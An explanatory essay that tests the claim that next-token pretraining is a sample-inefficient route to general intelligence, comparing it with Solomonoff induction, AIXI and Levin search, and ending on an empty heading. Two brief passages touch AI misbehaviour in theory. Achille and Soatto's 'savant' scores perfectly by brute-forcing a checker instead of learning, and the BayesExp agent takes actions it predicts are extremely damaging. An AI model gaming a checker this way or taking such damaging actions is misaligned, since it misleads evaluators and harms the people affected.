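# Whether next-token pretraining is a sample-inefficient route to general intelligence, and how that could be tested

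## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it mostly by having it predict the next piece of text across enormous amounts of writing. Some critics accept that this training could in principle lead to general intelligence, but argue that it needs far more data than a better method would. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "route", "inefficient" and "general intelligence".

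### How next-token pretraining works

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("unpredictable" might become "un", "predict" and "able"). The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is the next token in the document. Text suits this method unusually well because, as *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out, a model can rank tokens and give each a probability, while video has no such clean units.

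The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the prediction loss, or cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Suppose the text so far is "On the mat" and it continues "sat a cat". The model gives "sat", "a" and "cat" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 in turn. With base-2 logarithms, the penalties are 2, 1 and 3 bits, so the loss is 2 bits per token (about 1.39 nats). A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same loss. Training then changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the tokens that appeared slightly more probable. If the probability of "cat" rises from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to about 1.67 bits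 per token.

The loss can't fall to zero. "On the mat sat a" could just as well have continued with "dog", and because of that randomness even a perfect predictor has some loss. The loss above this minimum is called the excess loss, and it's the only part that learning can remove.

Pretraining is this procedure at very large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its recent models, gives 32 trillion tokens of pretraining for the smaller of two models and 33 trillion for the larger, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Both are also trained to predict several tokens ahead, so "next-token" is a slight simplification. In the next stage, post-training, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist first imitated good examples and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers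 that score well and so makes the model more likely to produce such answers. A single model then learned to match the specialists.

A trained model can also learn a task from the text in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. *Scaling hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, describes the model doing arithmetic, translating and unscrambling anagrams when its prompt included some examples, though it had been trained only to predict the next word.

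There is no good public figure for how much of the training of the largest developers' current frontier systems is still next-token prediction. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing power. Where developers have disclosed the split, it varies a lot. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, pretraining took most of the GPU hours and post-training a "non-trivial share". Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training used more computation than pretraining the underlying model, though this is a company's own statement about a specialised coding product. The claim therefore concerns a stage that used most of the training computation until about 2023 and may now use less than half in some systems.

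According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If so, those gains aren't direct evidence for or against next-token prediction. Pretraining still matters, however. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the model's results after reinforcement learning.

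### Data, computation and size

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. Parameter count is the size of the network and doesn't measure either kind of efficiency. The three are easy to confuse because developers have tended to increase data, computation and network size together.

A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ. Three learners reach the same loss on the same test text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token read.

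| Learner | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Times read | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rereader | 10 billion | 10 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Miniature | 0.2 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Rereader is the most sample-efficient of the three and the least compute-efficient, since it needs a tenth of Skimmer's text but twenty times the computation. Miniature is the smallest and needs the most text. Skimmer takes the least computation to train. A company with plenty of text and too few chips would build Skimmer, and that choice would be no evidence about whether Rereader was possible. Developers who could collect text cheaply from the internet have probably been in roughly this position, so their use of a data-hungry method is weak evidence that no method needing less data exists.

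The universal algorithms that critics cite also differ in whether a computer can run them. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) calls Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs that fit the data, "a theoretical, optimal general-purpose learning algorithm". No computer can run it or AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with a similar mixture. A computer could run Levin search, which executes all candidate programs in parallel until one passes a check. The difficulty is how long it takes, as the subtitle of *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) suggests ("It's All About Time"). So critics who liken next-token training to Levin search are objecting to how much computation it needs, while those who compare it unfavourably with Solomonoff induction are objecting to how much data it needs.

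### Two meanings of "route"

"Route" can mean the training process, which begins with random parameters and ends with a working model. It can also mean the finished model's ability to learn something new.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposes a formal definition of intelligence, distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates. When researchers train a network to play a game, the intelligent system is the procedure that builds and trains the network. The trained network is a skill program, a fixed record of what the system could do at that point. Language models fit this scheme awkwardly because a trained model can still learn from its context while its weights stay fixed.

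A training process that needs many examples can therefore produce a learner that needs few. In a comment on Cole Wyeth's *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025), Vladimir Nesov writes that the relevant training process for human minds is natural selection. If that analogy is right, comparing pretraining to a childhood means comparing how a learner is built with how one that evolution already built is taught. The analogy can be disputed, because children do seem to learn language from what they hear and evolution stored no text, but anyone who cites the gap between how much data models and children need has to take a position on it.

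People who call language models inefficient learners can mean different things. Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, suspects that the models can't learn efficiently in context or keep learning from one conversation to the next, which is a complaint about the finished model. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page by a critic of the AI industry, makes a complaint about training, observing that the author's four-month-old will learn to speak without first scraping Wikipedia en masse. An experiment that counted pretraining tokens would help assess the complaint about training but would be barely relevant to Wyeth's.

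### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence may mean broad competence, the ability to do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, including tasks unlike those in training. Chollet instead defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns its priors (what it has before any practice) and its experience into skill over a stated range of tasks, taking into account how hard it is to generalise to them.

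Chollet's reason is that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by hard-coding a solution or adding data. His example is a lookup table that stores many situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, the table could master any video game without getting any better at generalising.

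To make this precise he needs a measure of how far a test departs from the training. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs s (its Kolmogorov complexity), and let H(s | r) be the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it gets r for free. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

where TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations and Sol is the shortest one that reaches the required skill on the test. If TrainSol already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. If knowing it is no help at all in writing Sol, the difficulty is close to one. A learner whose training data covered nearly every kind of situation on the test has faced little difficulty in this sense, and so its success earns little credit.

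Under this definition, the claim becomes roughly that a method that needs a lot of data is a poor way to learn from little data. That is nearly true by definition, but not quite, because "route" is ambiguous. A training process that needs a lot of data might still produce a model that learns new skills efficiently, and whether it does is a question for experiment.

Readers can reject Chollet's definition of intelligence, which he offers as one researchers can use, not as the "one true" account. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds Chollet's hard to satisfy by adding training data,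 because it is based on how much data an ordinary person needs for a novel puzzle. It also warns that a definition tied to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

General intelligence is better read as broad competence here, so that evidence could overturn the claim. Under that reading, a skill counts in full even if it took a huge amount of text to learn, and how much text it took is a separate question.

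### The four premises

Read this way, the claim breaks into four premises:

1. Predicting sequences suffices in principle: a perfect predictor of text would have to be generally intelligent.
2. Low loss brings general intelligence in practice, in networks that people can actually train.
3. The method needs far more data than another possible learner would need to reach the same competence.
4. The method itself is the cause, as opposed to the size of the models, the priors they start with or the choice of data.

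The usual argument for premise 1 relies on examples. To predict what follows "5 + 4 =", a model has to know some arithmetic, and to predict the end of a proof, it would have to know some mathematics. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes how some people extended this argument to hope that a good enough predictor would complete "The solution to alignment is:" with an actual solution to the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims we intend, a conclusion the paper disputes.

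Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because the loss is an average and equal reductions count the same whichever token they come from. In the example above, raising the probability of "a" from 1/2 to 1 lowers the loss on that token by one bit, and so does raising the probability of "cat" from 1/8 to 1/4. A falling loss therefore doesn't by itself show whether a model has got better at grammar or at thinking. If either premise is false, the claim overrates next-token prediction, which would not be a route to general intelligence at all.

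Premise 3 depends on what "possible" means. If the better learner is an ideal that no computer can run, the premise may be true but of little practical interest. If it's a human, then a more sample-efficient learner certainly exists, but it has priors from evolution that an untrained network lacks. The most useful comparison would be with another training method that someone could build and run on the same text.

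Premise 4 is the one that should change what researchers do. Suppose that models need far more data than people, and that larger networks or better-chosen text would close the gap without a change in objective. Premise 3 would then be true of today's models, but replacing next-token prediction would not help.

Wyeth holds something close to the whole claim, though he presents it in a different order. He accepts a strong form of premise 1, that perfectly calibrated models "would basically be omniscient oracles". But he argues that perfect prediction would require highly general agency, and that because nobody knows how to train that, we shouldn't expect training to get anywhere near perfect prediction. On premise 4, he partly blamed next-token training, which he thought left models almost unable to deliberate across tokens (he corrected this in part after a reader objected). He never states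 premise 3 outright, though his suspicion about learning in context comes closest. *AI Learning Efficiency* asserts premise 3 but little else of the claim. Its heading, "A General AI Would Learn More Efficiently", treats learning from less data as a mark of general intelligence, which is close to Chollet's definition.

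## What Solomonoff induction and AIXI prove about learning from data

The comparison with universal algorithms draws on work that began in 1964, when Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that can learn any pattern a computer program could generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it into an agent, AIXI, which also chooses actions. Solomonoff and others also proved that the prediction method needs about as little data as any method could, so it is strange to liken a method that needs a lot of data to it.

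### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually written K(x) (Chollet's H), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will print it. K can't be computed in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no general way to tell whether they will ever print x.

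Solomonoff used program length to decide how plausible a string is before any data come in. His universal prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. M(x) is also the probability that the computer prints something beginning with x when it reads random coin flips as its program. A 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries and a 20-bit program about once in a million, so M favours strings with short explanations without ruling out the others.

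Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning on the data it has seen. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the probability that y follows x as M(xy)/M(x). Suppose, as a toy example, that only two programs print strings beginning with 0101. One is 5 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 9 bits long and prints 1 next. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94 percent. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and later predictions follow the longer one.

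A second way to write the prior is as a weighted average of all computable probability distributions, where a distribution ν gets weight 2^−K(ν). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two versions agree up to a multiplicative constant. The second version makes the main theorem easier to prove.

### The convergence theorem

Suppose a source μ generates symbols one at a time, and some program can calculate the probability of each next symbol given the ones before it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff induction doesn't know μ, so it has some excess loss compared with a forecaster who does. The theorem puts a ceiling on the total:

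Σ over all t of E[log₂ μ(xₜ | earlier symbols) − log₂ M(xₜ | earlier symbols)] ≤ K(μ)

E is the average over sequences generated by μ. Because the bound applies to the sum over all time, the excess loss per symbol must shrink towards zero. If M is the sum over programs, the bound rises by a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. Solomonoff's 1978 version bounds the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this result the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

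The proof takes four steps:

1. The average that makes up M includes μ itself, with weight 2^−K(μ). The other terms can only add to it, so M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x) for every string x.
2. Taking logarithms gives log₂ μ(x) − log₂ M(x) ≤ K(μ).
3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so the left side is the sum, symbol by symbol, of the extra loss that M incurs compared with μ.
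4. Averaging over strings from μ gives the theorem. The right side doesn't contain the length of the string, so the ceiling holds however long the sequence gets.

Very little of this depends on the hypotheses being programs. Any weighted average of hypotheses that gives the true one weight w has a total excess loss of at most log₂(1/w) bits. With eight equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, the limit is 3 bits. Solomonoff contributed a set of hypotheses that contains everything computable, with weights that keep the excess loss low for simple sources.

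### A simple source and a complex one

If a 1,000-bit program can describe a source, Solomonoff induction has a total excess loss of at most 1,000 bits on it, however long the sequence. That averages at most 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols, and at most a millionth of a bit per symbol over a billion. If the source is deterministic, M can favour the wrong bit at most 1,000 times, because it loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less. The theorem doesn't specify when those mistakes happen. A source might print 01 repeatedly for a million symbols and then switch to something else, and M would probably get the switch wrong.

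Suppose a source takes a trillion bits to describe, and a learner gets 100 million words from it, or about 5 billion bits of ordinary 8-bit text. Assigning every bit a probability of one half would give a total loss of 5 billion bits. The theorem guarantees only that Solomonoff induction's excess loss stays below a trillion bits, 200 times more. The guarantee is nearly useless for any amount of text that a person could read.

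The method might still do well on such a source, because the average behind M also contains simpler programs that get μ approximately right. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that the total excess loss is at most the length of any approximate program plus that program's own excess loss. If a 10-million-bit program predicts the source with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per binary symbol, then over 5 billion symbols the bound is 10 million plus 50 million bits, or 0.012 bits per symbol, which is a useful guarantee. The theorem can't settle whether such a compact approximation exists for human writing, which is an empirical question.

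Other learners can't do much better across all sources either. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* cites a counting argument that, for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. For example, take sequences that start with 1,000 coin flips and continue with zeros forever. Describing one takes about 1,000 bits, and any predictor will get about half of the flips wrong. Similarly, a language model can't work out a minor politician's birthday from general principles, so it has to read it somewhere. Language models may therefore need so much text partly because there is so much to know, and changing the training objective wouldn't remove that part of the need.

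### Data and computation are separate costs

Solomonoff induction is thus about as sample-efficient as a learner without special knowledge of its data source can be. Quarel similarly writes in a forum comment that AIXI learns "as fast as any agent possibly could". This efficiency requires unlimited computation.

Solomonoff induction can be compared directly with pretraining because a training run is itself a program that predicts each token before learning from it. The run is therefore one of the programs in Solomonoff's average. If its code and random seed fit into a megabyte, or 8 million bits, then by the first two steps of the proof, M's total loss on the same text can exceed the run's by at most about 8 million bits. Over 10 trillion tokens, that is less than a millionth of a bit per token. So Solomonoff induction can't be appreciably less sample-efficient than next-token training, and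 it may be far more so. Anyone who calls next-token training "universal but sample-inefficient, like AIXI" is confusing data with compute.

Part of the comparison still holds. A proof that a method would eventually learn anything doesn't limit the resources it might need. The argument that language models will become generally intelligent because a large enough network can represent any program relies on a proof of this kind. It's fair to answer that there is a better proof for AIXI, which is still no use because of the computation it needs.

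The theory also provides a candidate for the better learner in premise 3, but the theorem does not guarantee that a version engineers could build would be as efficient.

### What AIXI adds to prediction

AIXI interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and then receives an observation o and a reward r. It assumes that some unknown program generates the observations and rewards in response to its actions, and it picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the next m steps:

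aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The round brackets after each maximum or sum show what it runs over. In the last sum, q runs over all programs that produce this history of observations and rewards in response to these actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior again, which gives a future more weight if short programs that fit the past would generate it. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. AIXI averages over what the environment might do and assumes that it will make the best choice at each later step. Planning takes a lot of computation even without the sum over programs. An agent with 4 actions and 16 possible observations that looks 8 steps ahead has 64⁸ futures to consider, or about 280 trillion.

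An agent's choices also determine which data it sees, whereas a predictor receives the same sequence whatever it guesses. The convergence result for AIXI is therefore weaker. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

### A version that runs

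Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW). They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set, prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The context tree weighting algorithm averages over all trees up to a given depth and gives smaller trees more weight, which preserves AIXI's preference for simplicity. The agent plans by sampling possible futures, sampling the promising ones more often.

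The agent started without knowing the rules of any task and ran on an ordinary workstation of the time. These are some of the resources it needed to play almost optimally:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Choosing between two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
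| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

It did at least as well as two rival learning algorithms on every task used to compare them. On a version of Pacman with a limited view of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

Half a million moves is a lot of practice for tic-tac-toe, but the figure overstates how badly the agent learned from what it saw, because its exploration schedule still had it moving at random about 60 percent of the time at the end of that stretch. Poker is a hard test because the best possible average gain is 1/18 of a chip per round, and luck hides differences that small. But much of the inefficiency probably comes from the trees. The agent has to estimate separate numbers for each distinct context, so it can't discover the rule that three in a row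 wins and apply it to the whole board. Veness and colleagues say that the agent would need prohibitive amounts of experience wherever accurate prediction takes a large tree, and that it couldn't realistically cope with real-world images or audio.

So the charge of sample inefficiency fits this approximation much better than it fits AIXI, because reducing the computation enough to run the method meant giving up most of the hypotheses that had let it learn quickly. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) similarly describes other computable approximations of Solomonoff induction as significantly less data-efficient than the original. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the wider family of approximations still isn't practical, but takes them to suggest that agents can get closer to AIXI's performance with more data and computation, given the right algorithms.

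### Dependence on the universal machine

All these definitions depend on the choice of a fixed universal computer. For prediction, this choice matters fairly little in the long run. One universal computer can run another's programs once it has a compiler for them, so switching computers changes K(μ), and with it the upper bound on excess loss, by at most the compiler's length.

With limited data, that constant can be decisive. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors, and one can always pick a perverse machine on which every program is that long. One can also pick a machine with a detailed model of English built in, so that a few bits would describe most English text. In practice, choosing the machine means choosing a prior. The theory allows for the possibility that evolution gave people something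 like the second machine, but provides no evidence that it did. If it did, a child could learn a language from much less speech than a learner with no built-in knowledge would need, even if both learned equally well from each sentence.

For an agent, the wrong machine can be ruinous even with unlimited data. Leike and Hutter prove this with two constructions. In the first, the machine scrambles the agent's early actions with random bits, so that whatever the agent does looks equally good to it over a limited lifetime. The second, which they call the dogmatic prior, works for any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can carry out:

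1. Pick a policy, such as "do nothing", and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it. After the first deviation, the reward is zero forever.
2. Give this environment a very large share of the prior, and the ordinary universal mixture nearly all the rest.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of experience can shift the balance between them.
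4. Deviating therefore always looks disastrous. If the ordinary mixture starts with 1 percent of the weight that the hostile environment has, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from any deviation, on a scale where the maximum is 1. It sticks to the policy for as long as the ordinary mixture predicts more than 0.01 from doing so.

A prior like this can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the built-in policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then average 1/3 per guess, while random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is an exception, because the prospect of later penalties doesn't affect its choices.

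These results weaken two claims that AIXI is optimal. The first is Hutter's proof that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every policy, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish all others. The second claim is that AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. *From AGI to ASI* still treats AIXI as the upper bound on this measure. That is true if AIXI and the measure use the same universal Turing machine, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

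Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural choices, but it is hard to define a natural one. An earlier attempt to define it by how easily machines simulate one another failed because the distribution it required doesn't exist. Requiring short compilers to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. It might not even exclude the dogmatic prior, since by Leike and Hutter's own figures the compilers are short in both directions when the policy is simple.

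More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent, BayesExp, that approaches optimal behaviour whichever machine it uses and has to take actions it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

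These failures don't carry over to pretraining, where the model doesn't choose its data. Its predictions don't affect which text it sees, so the data eventually contradicts a bad initial assumption about the next token. The failures may matter more for reinforcement learning in post-training, where a model learns from its own attempts and might never try the approach that would have worked.

### Legg's limit on computable predictors

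Solomonoff's predictor takes a few lines to define and can learn every computable sequence. Legg proved that no program almost as simple can learn almost as much. His definition of success is generous, since a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how much data or time it needs.

For any predictor that runs on a computer, Legg constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every bit. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the earlier bits. The sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because a program for it needs only the predictor's code and an instruction to flip each prediction. So every predictor fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and one that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must contain roughly n bits. Legg also shows that roughly n bits are enough.

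This limit is weaker than it may sound. A simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a random string of a billion bits that repeats forever. Legg also proves that the sequences only complex predictors can learn take an enormous amount of computation to generate. If a program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, a single short predictor will eventually learn the sequence by trying every program up to a growing length, though this takes an impractical amount of computing time. A predictor that has to be fast is easier to defeat, because generating a sequence that defeats it takes little more computation than running the predictor.

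For a language model, the theorem concerns what the predictor contains before it sees the sequence. A training program is short, so some fairly simple sequences must exist that it could never learn. But the theorem gives no reason to think it can't learn human writing, because nobody writes to defeat a particular predictor. A trained model can contain trillions of bits learned from text, so Legg's limit allows it to learn far more varied sequences from its context than the training program alone could. Because Legg's definition of success allows unlimited data, the theorem doesn't show that next-token training, or any other computable method, has to be sample-inefficient.

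Legg's last result is that, above a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and axioms. He concludes that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

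## Levin search and universality paid for in time

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but one could run Levin search, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. On any problem whose answers a program can check, Levin search needs no training data and is slower than the fastest program for that problem by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be astronomically large.

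### How the search works

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces Levin search with an example of two programs. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal shares of the computing time. Instead, a program ℓ bits long gets a fraction 2^−ℓ of it. As long as no program is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most 1.

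A practical version works in rounds:

1. Choose a small time budget of T steps.
2. Run every program p for at most T × 2^−ℓ(p) steps, including the time it takes to check its output. With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets 4, and an 11-bit program doesn't run at all.
3. Stop at the first output that passes the check.
4. If none passes, double T and go back to step 2.

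Programs that would run forever do no harm, because each round cuts them off.

Suppose that some program A, which is ℓ(A) bits long, solves the problem in T_A steps, including the check. Then the time T_U that the universal search takes satisfies

T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A

because A gets one step in every 2^ℓ(A). By the time the whole search has taken 2^ℓ(A) × T_A steps, A has finished, unless another program has already passed the check. Nobody has to know which program A is. The bound assumes that the computer keeps all the programs in memory and runs them side by side with no overhead for switching. Working in rounds needs much less memory and takes at most four times as long.

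The factor 2^ℓ(A) doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but it doubles with each bit added to the solver's length. If A is 50 bits long and takes a millisecond, the factor is about 10¹⁵ and the search could take 36,000 years. If A were only 20 bits long, the factor would be about 10⁶ and the search would take about 17 minutes. Fifty bits is very short for a program, equal to about six characters of ordinary text.

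The choice of universal computer therefore matters much more for Levin search than for prediction. If a different computer adds 100 bits to every description, the upper bound on the search's running time grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, calls this doubling with every wasted bit the catch, but doubts that the factor has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and can still prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so he thinks people probably have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in, though he admits that this is only a feeling. The example is weak evidence about what is built in because, as he points out, such proofs are the work of many people who have read a great many papers.

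### A checker in place of data

Plain Levin search learns nothing from one problem to the next. It needs only time and a program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such programs exist for formal proofs and for code that must pass a set of tests, but nobody has one that can tell whether an obituary is good. Hutter later found an algorithm that doesn't need to verify its answers, but *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that it adds an even larger constant to the running time.

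Levin search can also learn from data because, as Levin points out, finding a short, fast program that reproduces the data is itself a search problem. This approach could have much of Solomonoff induction's sample efficiency, but the search would take far too long. For a 10-million-bit program that predicts English well, like the one imagined in the discussion of Solomonoff induction, the slowdown factor would be 2^10,000,000, a number with about three million digits.

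Of the methods compared so far, only next-token pretraining uses a lot of data:

| Method | Data | Computation | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | About as little as any general method | Unlimited | None |
| AIXI | Little, for predicting the results of actions it takes | Unlimited, including planning | A reward signal |
| Levin search | None | Finite, but multiplied by 2^(length of the solver) | A checker |
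| Next-token pretraining | Trillions of tokens | Large but affordable | None |

### How experience shortens the search

In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) worked out how a system could make Levin search faster by learning. He gave each candidate solution a probability p instead of a fixed length, where a length of ℓ bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−ℓ. If a correct candidate takes time t to generate and test, the search takes a small multiple of t/p, so anything that makes good candidates more probable makes the search faster.

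After each solved problem, the system looks for sequences of operations that recur in its solutions and gives them short codes. If the 50-bit solver contains a 35-bit routine that many earlier solutions also used, giving that routine a 5-bit code shrinks the solver to 20 bits and makes the search about a billion times faster.

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff estimated how much shortening is realistic. A standard compression method had shrunk a file of program code by a factor of 6.33. Much of that came from long names, which doesn't help a search, and he guessed that a factor of two or three would remain. Even a factor of two would cut one of his example searches from about 330 years to 100 seconds. But he noted that texts compress this well only when they are long, so the guided version of Levin search would need data, in the form of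 a long sequence of training problems, to save this much time.

Solomonoff claimed that the search would be within a factor of two of the fastest possible if the probabilities already contained everything known about the problem. He warned that this did not solve artificial intelligence, because someone or something still has to put that knowledge into the probabilities. He said he had programmed very little of the system.

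### How much time can data save?

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto of Amazon Web Services, applies Solomonoff's idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The time needed to find a particular chain of reasoning is its length divided by the probability that the model produces it. Dividing by the probability prevents a program from seeming faster because of a lucky guess. A program that guesses the first ten bits of a password and searches for the rest has about a thousandth of the work left, but its guess is right only about one time in a thousand.

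Their main result is about the best speed-up that training on data D can give:

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

I(h : D) is the algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits by which D shortens the shortest description of h. In the example above, experience saved 30 bits and made the search 2³⁰ times faster. The formula follows almost directly from the definition of expected work, since each bit saved doubles the probability of h and so halves that work.

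Achille and Soatto also show that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed K(q), the complexity of the source q that produces both the training data and the new problem. Old problems help with a new one only by providing information about their common source, and there are only K(q) bits of it to learn. If the source takes 10 bits to describe, no amount of data can make the search more than 1,024 times faster. They conclude that learning saves the most time when the world is complex. This is compatible with the usual view that simplicity helps learning, because a simple source takes little data to learn, after which more data gives no further speed-up.

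For human writing, they assume that there is always more to learn. They rely on Hilberg's law, according to which the information that one stretch of text shares with the next keeps growing as a power β of their length. With n training tokens and a chain of reasoning that is L tokens long, they get

log₂(speed-up) ≈ L^β − β × L / n^(1−β)

so longer solutions gain more from training. They put β at about 0.8 for natural language and estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens call for roughly 100,000 training tokens. This would be a striking figure for sample efficiency, but it doesn't follow from the formula. With those numbers, the second term is still about 800 bits, so the search would be 2⁸⁰⁰ times slower than with unlimited data. Getting that term down to about one bit would take something like 10²⁰ tokens. Achille and Soatto themselves call 100,000 tokens a clear underestimate for a model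 trained from scratch, partly because a real learner has to see a fact several times before it can tell that the fact is useful. The theory doesn't yet give a usable estimate of how much data a good learner would need.

Achille and Soatto also warn that a model with a checker and unlimited computation has no need to learn anything reusable, because it could get a perfect score by trying every possibility. They call such a model a savant. Suppose a problem takes 2⁵⁰ steps without any learning. A model limited to 2²⁰ steps has to learn 30 bits of relevant information from its training, one limited to 2⁴⁰ needs only 10, and one allowed 2⁵⁰ needs none. They recommend penalising models for the time they take and measuring success per unit of computation.

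This argument is about which behaviour earns the most reward. Achille and Soatto don't test experimentally whether large models become savants, and their formula suggests that the danger is limited in practice, since a thousand times more computation replaces only about ten bits of knowledge. The argument also doesn't apply to pretraining, where a model can't test different next tokens before assigning its probabilities. It is still a good reason to ask how many attempts a model made before attributing its test score to what it learned.

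The results depend on assumptions that fit real models unevenly. One is that answers can be checked, which is often true in mathematics and programming but not in most writing. Another is that training data and new problems come from the same source, which Achille and Soatto concede is not the case. Most important for sample efficiency, they assume that training extracts nearly all the useful information in the data, and they take the regular improvement of models with scale as a sign that it does. But a method could improve just as regularly while needing a thousand times more data than the best possible learner. The theory assumes, contrary to premise 3, that real training comes close to the best possible, so it can't be used to settle that question.

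### Is pretraining a universal search?

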